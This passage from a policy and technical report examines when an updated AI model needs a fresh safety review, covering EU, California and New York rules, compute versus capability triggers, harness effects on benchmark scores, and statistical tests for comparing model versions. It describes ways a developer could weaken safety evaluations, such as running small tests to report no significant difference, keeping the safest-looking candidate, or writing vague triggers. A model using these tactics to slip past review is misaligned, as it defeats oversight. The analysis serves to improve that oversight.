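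If a signatory is revising its report because of a deliberate change it intends to release, it must complete the new risk assessment and the revised report before releasing the change. This is the closest EU rules come to a release gate for modified models, although the signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to proceed.

There is a lighter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must normally have completed the full assessment already, so it plays much the same part as a reviewed baseline. The signatory has to show, for each risk separately, that:

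- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk;
- it knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly update otherwise required for its most capable models.

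This is a more demanding version of OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3. A developer that relies on the code must consider whether the new model's safeguards are worse, as well as compare the models' intelligence. The word "knows" weakens this requirement, because a developer that has not looked for a difference can truthfully report that it knows of none.

### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

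The AI Act has a more traditional test for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help doctors treat patients. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for a stated purpose. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if it alters that purpose, or if it affects compliance in a way the provider did not foresee or plan for in the assessment. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

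*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines several cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be substantial. Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups.

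In another variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer version, which significantly affects the product's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. A vendor that adopts a model developer's update may therefore have to reassess its product, even though the Commission regards the updated model as the same model.

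CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's estimate of surgical risk feeds into two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and monitor patients for deterioration after surgery. The first vendor retrains its system on data from more patients, under a plan it declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the other two systems now receive risk scores unlike those used to validate them. The combined system may have become less safe without a substantial modification to any part of it.

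Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the same test does not work for general-purpose models. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose that a modification could alter. The condition about compliance doesn't help either, because the test is meant to determine which duties a modified model has. The researchers saw some value in exempting changes that a provider had foreseen (discussed in a later section). But the provider would have to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour, and the researchers knew of no technique for doing this and doubted that one would appear soon.

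The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the rules are stricter for systems that public authorities use. Vendors therefore have some reason to avoid significant design changes to an old system, even when those changes would make it safer.

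The amendments also cover cases where one company substantially modifies another's system and becomes its provider. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the original provider must cooperate closely, which includes handing over technical documentation and disclosing known limitations and failure modes. Without that information, the new provider would have to assess a product it only partly understands.

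### California: "substantially modified", without a definition

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to frontier models. The National Law Review puts the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, and notes that the most demanding duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer may publish the report at the same time as the model. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* says deployment means making the model available to a third party, so an update that only the developer's own staff use does not require a report.

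The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "substantially modified", but an earlier California law defines a similar phrase. That law, which the bill's official summary mentions, requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 does not adopt this definition, though a court might still find it helpful.

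SB 53 instead leaves much of the decision to developers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. A developer can choose its own trigger, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer doesn't follow it. The law may therefore reward vagueness, because a precise trigger exposes the developer to enforcement, while a phrase like "unexpectedly significant" gives it room to argue. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, and they have no stated test for when a modified model needs a new report.

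Under the statute, the compute counted toward the frontier-model threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model although the first version was not. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would owe no report, because the law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold.

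Under SB 53, OpenAI could no longer withhold a report on a model like GPT-4.1 merely by declining to call it "frontier", because the law defines that word by computation. It would also be hard to describe GPT-4.1's large gain in software repair as insubstantial. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation GPT-4.1 took, so outsiders can't tell whether a similar model would be covered. Even when the law applies, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it has carried out under its own framework, and a system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't prescribe the tests or prevent the release.

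### New York, and an earlier Californian attempt

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a student of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. This would have partly closed the gap that the EU guidelines leave for small students of large teachers. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53, so developers can expect New York to treat most updates much as California does.

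California considered a numerical rule for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third. The main difference from the EU rule was that SB 1047 would have classed models below the threshold as derivatives and required the original developer to take reasonable care over their risks too. Developers who publish their weights objected strongly to the bill because it would have made them responsible for small modifications to their models.

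### Process and effect

Most of the tests for whom the law covers are based on the amount of computation, which a developer can estimate before training. Tests for whether an earlier assessment is still adequate tend to depend on the change's effects.

| Rule | What triggers it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk class | Total training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Process, with effect as an alternative |
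| EU, modification by another company | More than a third of the original computation | Process, as a proxy for effect |
| EU Code of Practice, revised report | The reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Effect |
| EU, high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Effect and purpose |
| California SB 53, coverage | Total training above 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Process |
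| California SB 53, new report | A "substantially modified" model | Undefined; large developers must state their own test |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Process |

The one-third rule is the most awkward of these because the Commission's principle concerns how much a modification changes the model, while the rule measures the training compute used to make the modification. The same model can therefore count as new under one and not the other. SB 53 avoids this conflict by basing its reporting requirement on neither test, but it leaves each large developer to choose its own.

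### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on any of these phrases. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or order its recall.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In November, Uuk (2026)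 reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

These reported subjects do not include whether a modified model counts as new, although questions about monitoring could raise that issue. If a provider's monitoring shows that an update has changed a model's risks and the provider has not revised its report, the AI Office can ask why, without first having to establish that the model is new.

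In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE. These guidelines are part of its work on high-risk systems, so they may do little to settle when a small fine-tune of a general-purpose model counts as a significant change.

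## Should the trigger be the change made or the capability shown?

A process trigger depends on how the developer made the new version, for example its architecture or training computation, and a capability trigger depends on how that version performs in tests. The evidence favours using both, at different points in the decision.

### What a developer knows before any test

Developers plan large training runs in detail because the runs are expensive, so they can estimate the computation before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that this makes compute the best first measure for deciding which models regulators should examine. Most of their reasons also apply to a company's internal rule. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to game,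 because a developer that cuts computation to stay under a limit will usually get a weaker model, whereas it might lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much real ability.

A compute limit also doesn't depend on testers knowing what to look for. If a long training run gives a model an ability that nobody has written a test for, the run will still exceed the limit.

Heim and Koessler treat compute as a rough proxy for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting text), as does loss with capability and capability with risk. They conclude that such a crude measure should have only modest consequences. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to oversight and testing, and the test results should determine most of the safeguards. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies very large online platforms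 by counting users and then requires those platforms to assess their own risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute thresholds as an initial filter, not as a substitute for capability thresholds.

This scheme has a gap for modified models because Heim and Koessler would count only the computation used in the initial training run. Their reasons are that the known relationships between compute and performance describe that run, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. But every version built on the same base model then has the same compute figure, so the filter can't be used to tell an update from its predecessor. Heim and Koessler suggest testing enhanced versions again periodically and whenever they form a new model family, so within a family only the periodic tests would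 apply.

### Compute predicts large differences better than small ones

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how well compute predicts performance, using scores from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from breaking down the scores of the top models and the second from the spread across the whole sample.

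Compute predicts scores well at the frontier partly because it grew so much. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model at the start, whereas an update may use only 1% more than its predecessor. The researchers estimate that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. On the same curve, 1% more compute would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If only compute mattered, most fine-tuning would make no visible difference to scores.

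Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between models, even after allowing for compute, release period and developer. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th, and on a mathematics test the ratio was 186. They suggest that fine-tuning and specialisation account for some of this difference, and those are the things a developer changes in an update.

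*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". The two works measure different things, which explains the apparent conflict with the finding of 80–90%. Mertens and colleagues estimated compute from each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and their data end in March 2025. *Beyond Training* includes ability that users can get from a finished model through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. It keeps compute thresholds as a pre-screen and objects only to relying on them alone.

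### Small training runs with large effects

The case for a capability trigger starts with the fact that harm depends on what a model can do, however it learned to do it. Training that uses little compute can add a lot of ability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques for improving a finished model. For each, they estimated the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's test score. If a fine-tuned model scores as well as an ordinary model trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

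Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a computer checked | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% |
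| Training a second model to choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05%, but about 200 times the running cost |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests and over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% |

Every technique in the table uses far less compute than the EU's one-third limit for modifications by other companies. Yet each had a larger effect on at least one test than a fourfold increase in compute, the point at which Anthropic's old policy required a comprehensive assessment.

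These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. They ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have used tests that favored a new technique. Some comparisons also involved inefficiently trained large models, which exaggerates the gain. But the contrast between cost and effect is too large for these problems to account for, and later experience with reinforcement learning has supported it.

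Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for the initial training run as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the initial training. It concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI hasn't published the figures. If Epoch is right, a reviewer comparing the two models' total training compute would have seen a decrease.

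Epoch AI illustrates the savings from post-training with a model that costs $200 million in initial training and $2 million in post-training. Tripling the post-training would add $4 million, or 2% of the total. Epoch says this could be at least as useful as tripling the initial training, which would add $400 million. A trigger based on total compute would treat the first change as negligible and the second as very large.

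A developer can avoid part of this problem by comparing post-training with earlier post-training. In the example, the $4 million would count as a threefold increase. Reinforcement learning is also becoming a larger share of the total. Epoch cites an estimate that developers were increasing it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of the initial run to the same size in eight months, so the pace could not last long. Heim and Koessler's point that later training is too small to count no longer holds for models trained this way, though it was reasonable in 2024.

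### One update can have several sizes

Effective compute was meant to solve this problem by converting different kinds of improvement into a single number. Anthropic's fourfold limit was measured in it, as was the sixfold buffer meant to give warning before a model became dangerous. The conversion can work reasonably well for a broad improvement, such as a larger initial training run, but many updates are narrower.

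Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning the model in the last row of the table on scientific papers was worth 5 times the compute on two of the tests, 67 times on a set of university problems and 1,700 times on MATH, a set of competition problems. They thought some of their estimates were implausibly high. Even without the highest, the estimates range from 5 to 67 times, so the update has no single effective compute. A developer could report that the update had just exceeded a fourfold limit or had exceeded it many times over, depending on which test it used.

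Some changes, such as adding a browser, have no equivalent in training compute, because a model without tools can't browse the web however much compute went into training it.

Anthropic's buffer required the even harder task of predicting what a model could do with six times the effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not make such predictions confidently, but it judged the immediate risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth improvement is a poor assumption for an update trained intensively on one skill, because the gain comes from the choice of training material as well as from scale.

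Anthropic later switched to periodic Risk Reports and announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the fourfold trigger, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks.

### The same weights can score 62.7% and 99.9%

A model's results can also change when its weights do not. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two sets of scores for it. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

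| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they fit. With those features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without them. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

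OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long and discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

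For a release review, a better harness has much the same effect as a cleverer model, even though neither harness here arguably made the model cleverer. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so the low scores may show only that the test was holding the models back. But a developer that tests a model in a poor harness will underestimate what customers can do with it, and one that later improves the harness will let customers do more without any training that would trigger a review.

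Someone other than the developer can also make the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness Nvidia built. A trigger based on the developer's changes could not have caught this, because Anthropic had changed nothing.

These results don't show that a new harness would raise dangerous abilities by as much. ARC-AGI-3 rewards a model for remembering what it learned many moves earlier, so memory features matter more than usual. They would probably matter less in a test of separate biology questions, and more in a cyberattack with many steps.

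Giving a model more compute while it runs can improve its performance, much as a better harness can. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in running compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in initial training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual running compute could then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. The first figure is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the second is far above it.

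The main limit on this, Ord points out, is that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, although developers have been raising those plateaus quickly. He also explains that lawmakers can't simply add running compute to the threshold, because whether a model was covered would then depend on how each customer used it. Developers have an easier task, because they set the limits on reasoning and tool use in their own products and can treat an increase in those limits as a change that needs testing.

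### What capability tests can miss

A capability trigger would respond to the cheap fine-tune and the better harness, but only if the developer ran the right tests in the right way, which is a lot to assume.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. But Davidson and colleagues had estimated that chain-of-thought prompting alone improved results on many tests by more than a ninefold increase in compute would. They got much lower figures from another set of models, so the true effect is uncertain. If the higher estimate is right, leaving out this one technique could hide a larger difference than Anthropic's sixfold buffer was meant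 to cover.

Better elicitation reduces this error but can't remove it, because people keep finding new techniques after a release. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of dangerous ability as a lower bound. They suggest that developers apply safeguards at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous.

Elicitation also can't reveal abilities that the test suite doesn't cover. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on industrial control manuals to help engineers, but the developer's cyber tests cover only web applications. The new version might be much better at disrupting a power station and still get the same score, in which case the training data would have been a better warning than the test results.

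Developers can also weaken a test by using it to choose between versions. If a team trains ten candidates and keeps the one that looks safest on a benchmark, some of that candidate's good result will be luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores used to select it, and testing the complete configuration the developer will deploy, including memory, tool policies and workflows.

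### Which changes can alter behaviour?

In a study published by the Joint Research Centre in October 2025, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to use process information without relying on compute alone. The first step is to sort changes by whether they can affect behaviour at all.

Fine-tuning (including distillation), unlearning, pruning and quantisation alter the model itself. A new storage format cannot, and neither can different chips or faster algorithms if the outputs stay the same, which a developer should check on a sample of inputs. Prompting, tools, harnesses and new ways of selecting the model's answers belong in a separate group.

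For this last group, Pacchiardi and colleagues list measures that might predict how much behaviour will change:

- the cost of the modification in money;
- the compute it used;
- the amount and variety of its training data;
- the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights changed or the loss of numerical precision.

A developer can express these measures as absolute figures or relative to the original model. Not every measure suits every method. Quantisation needs no training data and, in the study's scheme, uses no meaningful amount of compute, so a compute trigger would never lead to a review of a quantised model. Low-rank adaptation uses less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same compute figure can mean different things for the two methods.

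It also matters whether an update adds or removes a skill, because adding one is much harder. A modest amount of compute could erase a model's knowledge of chemistry but might not be enough to teach it chemistry. A single compute limit would therefore be too strict for additions or too loose for removals. Developers also can't assume that an update that removes something is safe, since it may have removed part of the safeguards (see "Can an update be unsafe without being more capable?").

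Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing each measure before anyone relies on it. For a given method, such as quantisation, a researcher would:

1. choose the measures that describe the change, such as the number of bits used to store each weight;
2. design experiments that vary those measures systematically, for example by storing weights in 8, 6 and 4 bits;
3. apply them to several models;
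4. test each model before and after, and record how far its profile of capabilities moves;
5. set a limit on the measure only if it predicts the movement well enough.

They recommend starting with the few methods that developers use most, such as low-rank adaptation, distillation and quantisation, because covering every method would be impractical.

This is a sensible programme, but it would need some changes to support a release trigger. The models in the study's worked example, which include GPT-2, are far smaller and weaker than those that now raise serious safety concerns, and a relationship found in small models may not hold in large ones. The capability profile covers broad abilities, so it could miss a gain confined to virology. A measure that predicts the typical change well may still do badly on the rare update that changes a model far more than expected, which is the kind of update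 it is most important for a safety trigger to catch. Developers are better placed than regulators to do this work because they already hold training records and test results for many versions of their own models, so they could run much of the analysis without new experiments.

### Letting the process decide whether to test

Under the combined rule, a developer uses the change made to decide whether to test the new version, and the test results to decide how much further review it gets. Heim and Koessler propose a similar rule for regulators, but their filter has to exclude most of the world's models. A developer's filter only has to sort its own releases, so it can let far more through to testing.

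Suppose a developer releases 12 updates a year, a short automated check costs $50,000 and a full review costs $10 million. Checking every update would cost $600,000 a year, or 6% of the price of one full review. A compute limit that exempted half of the updates would save $300,000 a year, which isn't worth the risk of exempting a fine-tune as cheap and effective as those in the table. A better filter would exempt only changes that cannot alter behaviour and send everything else, including new tools, harnesses and reasoning limits, to the short check.

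If 1,000 customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the same checks would cost $50 million. That developer would need a narrower filter. It could reasonably start with compute or the content of the training data, as long as it also tests a sample of the exempt versions to see what the filter misses.

This rule largely avoids the circularity in OpenAI's policy, under which a developer may have to test an update to learn whether it needs testing. An outsider can also check whether a developer changed the weights more easily than whether a gain was "unexpectedly significant", which is a matter of opinion.

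The second half of the rule is weaker, because a short check can miss the same things as any other capability test. If the results alone decide how much review follows, a model with an untested ability will pass. Developers should therefore keep using process information after the first decision. They can use it to choose the tests, so that the model trained on industrial control manuals is tested on industrial systems. An unusually large training run should go to full review even if the short check finds nothing, because that is where an ability nobody thought to test is most likely to appear. Nobody yet has the data to set an exact threshold for "unusually large". Until someone does, a developer could, at each run, compare all the training added since the reviewed baseline with the total post-training done up to that baseline.

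The rule also needs a time limit, since a harness like Nvidia's can make a model more capable even when its developer has changed nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends basing the frequency of tests on both a fixed period and the change in effective compute, partly to allow for improvements made after training. It gave a zero on this point to one developer that had promised to retest its models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" but had given no specific schedule.

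## How can two versions of a model be compared?

The result of a short check depends on how the developer compares the update with an earlier version. Two versions can have the same average score and still answer many questions differently. They can also agree on almost every question and differ on the few that matter for safety.

### Capability profiles

An average benchmark score combines results from easy and hard questions and from different skills. A capability profile instead scores several abilities separately, based on how difficult a task the model can do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, proposed a profile of four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

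The scoring method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). A language model uses written rubrics to grade how much of each ability a task demands. For example, a task might need little searching but a lot of reasoning. To measure a model's reasoning at level 3, testers take the tasks that demand level-3 reasoning, discard any that demand more than level 3 of another ability, and calculate how often the model succeeds. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

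Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could do a level-3 task and one in 10,000 a level-4 task. They acknowledge that collecting the human data would be difficult. They also say testers can cover specific areas by grading new sets of tasks in the same way. A release review would need these added tasks, because none of the four abilities is specific to biology or cybersecurity.

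### Two ways to measure the distance

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two versions by the distance between their profiles. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all abilities, and the L∞ distance is the largest single difference. The table shows both distances for two hypothetical updates of the same baseline.

| Version | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Learning and abstraction | Reasoning | L1 from baseline | L∞ from baseline |
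|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Update A | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Update B | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.05 | 3.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Update B is slightly better than the baseline at everything, while update A is much better at reasoning and has barely changed otherwise. On a scale calibrated against people, the baseline can do reasoning tasks that about one person in 3,200 can do, compared with one in 5,600 for update B and one in 20,000 for update A. The L1 distance is the same for both updates, so it doesn't distinguish a jump in one ability from a small general gain. The L∞ distance does, because it measures only the largest change in any one ability, which is greater for update A.

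Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless prefer L1, because it counts changes in every ability and successive changes add up. If one update raises comprehension by 0.3 and the next raises reasoning by 0.3, the L1 distance from the original grows to 0.6, while the L∞ distance stays at 0.3. L1 suits their legal purpose, for which they wanted a measure that responds to broad changes, since a general-purpose model is defined by its breadth. A safety reviewer, however, has more reason to worry about update A.

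Neither distance distinguishes gains from losses. If update A's reasoning had fallen to 2.7 instead of rising to 4.3, neither distance would change. A developer can easily fix this by keeping the sign of each change and counting only the gains when it decides whether a model has become more capable.

### Agreement answer by answer

A profile records how often a model succeeds at each level of difficulty, so two versions with the same profile can still differ on individual questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of agreement on individual answers. It corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. For example, two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% of them by chance.

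CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each multiple-choice question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The average over all the questions is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options, and p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer, then:

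chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The term p₁p₂ covers questions that both models get right. The rest covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models, and a negative value means less.

When a model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can use a discrete version of CAPA that assigns probability 1 to the answer the model gave. Suppose two versions of a model take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both get 80% right, and they give the same answer to 90 questions. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71.

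High agreement can still hide the kind of gain a release review looks for. Suppose the 100 questions come in five groups of 20, from easiest to hardest. The old version gets the four easier groups entirely right and the hardest group entirely wrong. The new version gives identical answers except that it solves half of the hardest group. The two versions again agree on 90 answers, and CAPA is 0.63. Both this update and the earlier one would pass a threshold of 0.6, although here the new version solves questions at a level of difficulty where the old one solved none. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that agreement can also fall without a change in capability.

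CAPA also gives the same value when the old and new versions are swapped. It is more useful for finding narrow changes, because a tester can calculate it on a small benchmark about one subject. If agreement on virology questions is much lower than on everything else, the developer knows to examine virology next, but doesn't yet know whether the model improved.

### Testing both versions on the same questions

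To find out whether one version is better, the developer can give both the same questions and count where they differ. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted a test for this that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. They used it to detect losses from compression, but it works equally well for gains. Suppose two versions answer 1,000 questions with these results:

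| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 460 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 440 |

The old version scored 50% and the new one 52% on the same 1,000 questions. The versions had the same result on 900 of them, and those don't help show which is better. Of the other 100, the new version got 60 right and the old one 40. If the versions were equally good, the new one would get 60 or more of these right less than 3% of the time, so the gain is probably real. If the developer treated the scores as coming from separate samples, the gain would look like noise, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points.

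With this method, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a drop of as little as 0.3% to the model rather than chance. They recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, since these use compute without adding information. Reviewers should be careful with this advice before a release, because the hardest questions may look useless while every version fails them, but they are where a new ability would first appear.

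A small net gain can also hide much larger changes in both directions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law, although chance could have produced its total number of losses. In the Llama comparison, asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

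When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 as a judge of search results, under one prompt it misjudged 6.7% of the results that Llama 3 had judged correctly, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026).

A one-point rise in a safety test's biology score could result from a large gain in laboratory troubleshooting and a loss in textbook recall. A developer should therefore report results by topic, along with how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

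### "No significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had used only 200 questions and the results had kept the same proportions. The new version would have won 12 of the 20 disagreements. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still win 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the developer could report no significant difference. The gain would still be 2 points, but the smaller test is less able to detect it. A developer that wanted to avoid full reviews could get this result regularly by running small tests.

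Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that a claim of equivalence needs a different test. The developer first declares a margin, the largest difference it is prepared to ignore, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain as large as the margin and one to rule out a loss that large.

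The number of questions needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. With d as the share of questions on which only one version is right, and m as the margin, Singh's formula at the usual 5% significance level is approximately:

questions needed = 6.18 × d / m²

If the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, a 2-point margin takes about 1,550 questions and a 1-point margin about 6,200. A 200-question test is enough only for a margin of about 5.6 points. These figures are minimums because they assume the versions are equal, and any real difference makes the margin harder to meet.

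Singh's formula gives about a 60% chance of establishing equivalence between two equal models, not the 80% Singh presents, because equivalence takes two tests and each has a 20% chance of failing. Raising the chance to 80% would take roughly 38% more questions. The formula is right for a developer that only wants to rule out a gain, because that takes one test. This will often be the case in a release review.

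Developers rarely do any of this, at least for compressed models. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a numerical margin declared in advance, and none came with the individual answers it was based on. He also examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The average scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

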